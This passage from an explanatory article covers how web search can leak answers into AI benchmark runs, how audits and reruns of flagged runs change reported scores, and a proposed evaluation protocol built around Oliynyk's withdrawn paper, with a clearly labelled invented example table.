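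A first audit can miss leaks. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every record of Claude Opus 4.6's runs with search. People then checked the flagged records and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. An improved version of the review later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

When an audit finds a leak, the evaluator has to decide how to score the answer. Leaving it as correct gives the model credit for lookup, but marking it wrong assumes the model would have failed without the leak. Anthropic's reruns of flagged BrowseComp questions suggest this assumption is often false. The team of Opus 4.6 agents still got eight of its 11 flagged questions right without the leaks. Anthropic reran another 11 flagged questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only five answers were still correct. The overall score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

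The difference between eight and five could easily be due to chance, but the results show why an evaluator shouldn't apply a fixed discount to flagged answers. The share that survives will depend on the model and how hard the questions are. It could be much lower for errors in proofs, because models still miss many of them.

A rerun should include the flagged answers that were wrong as well as those that were right. A leaked page can mislead a model, for instance when it contains a vague comment or describes a different version of the paper. Rerunning only the right answers could only lower the score, so the adjusted score would be slightly too low.

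### A protocol for one withdrawn paper

Oliynyk's paper can show how to combine these safeguards. The evaluator starts with the first version, from August 2002, with its original abstract, and gives the file a neutral name. The reference error is the faulty proof of Lemma 7.4. Since Oliynyk thought the lemma itself was probably true, the evaluator should decide before the first run whether an answer that calls the lemma false will count as finding the error.

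The evaluator also lists the sources known to describe the error, including the paper's arXiv page and probably the collection by Rao and colleagues. The withdrawal comment has been public since 2004, so any current model may have seen it in training. Asking the model to identify the error from only the title and original abstract may reveal whether it has, but a more recent paper would be better for a real test.

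The evaluator first gives the model the paper, without search or code tools, and asks it to report up to five problems. The evaluator repeats this ten times because a single run gives only a hit or a miss, and the model may answer differently the next time.

For the restricted-search run, the evaluator keeps the model version, grading and number of runs the same. The prompt differs only in its search rules and in asking the model to name the source for any claim it looked up. The search tool covers a frozen collection of work published before August 2002, which includes the full texts of the papers Oliynyk cites but no version of Oliynyk's own paper. Any code the model runs has no internet connection.

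If building a frozen collection is too expensive, the evaluator can use live search with filters. The software would block the paper's title, its arXiv number and the known copies of the comment in every search result and page. It would also apply a date limit and recheck the dates of the results. Filtered live search is weaker than a frozen collection, so the audit has to be more thorough.

With only one paper, a human auditor can read all ten search logs and note whether the model saw that the paper had been withdrawn, where the error was, or a full description of the error. Extracts in search results count as seen even if the model never opened the page. The auditor should not know in which runs the model found the error, since it would be natural to look harder for leaks in those runs. In a test with hundreds of papers, a model could screen the logs first and people could check what it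 flags.

The evaluator then blocks each leaked source and repeats every flagged run from the beginning, because continuing the old run would leave the leaked text in the model's context. The evaluator also needs to audit the new logs, since the model may find the same information somewhere else.

Suppose that the model finds the error in four of the ten tool-free runs and in seven of the ten with restricted search. The audit flags four of the search runs, all of them hits, and two of the four reruns are hits. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the treatment of flagged runs matters:

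| Condition | Hits in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Tool-free | 4 |
| Restricted search, before the audit | 7 |
| Restricted search, flagged runs marked wrong | 3 |
| Restricted search, flagged runs replaced by reruns | 5 |

Search appears to help a great deal before the audit, but it appears harmful if the flagged runs are marked wrong. The reruns give the fairest estimate, five hits, which is too close to the result without tools to show any effect. Even a larger difference would apply only to this paper, so an evaluator would need to repeat the comparison on many papers to learn how much search helps in general.

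The evaluator should report all four results, the number of flagged runs and what each leak revealed. Other researchers also need the model version, the prompts, the blocklist, the date limit and a description of the frozen collection. The evaluator should also explain how the audit worked and who or what decided that a page was a leak.

Publishing the full logs would let others check the audit, but Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread a test's contents beyond their original source. Here, the logs would put the paper's title next to its error and the pages that describe the error. CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to keep part of a test private could publish the records for a representative subset of tasks, and that developers could share solutions only on request.
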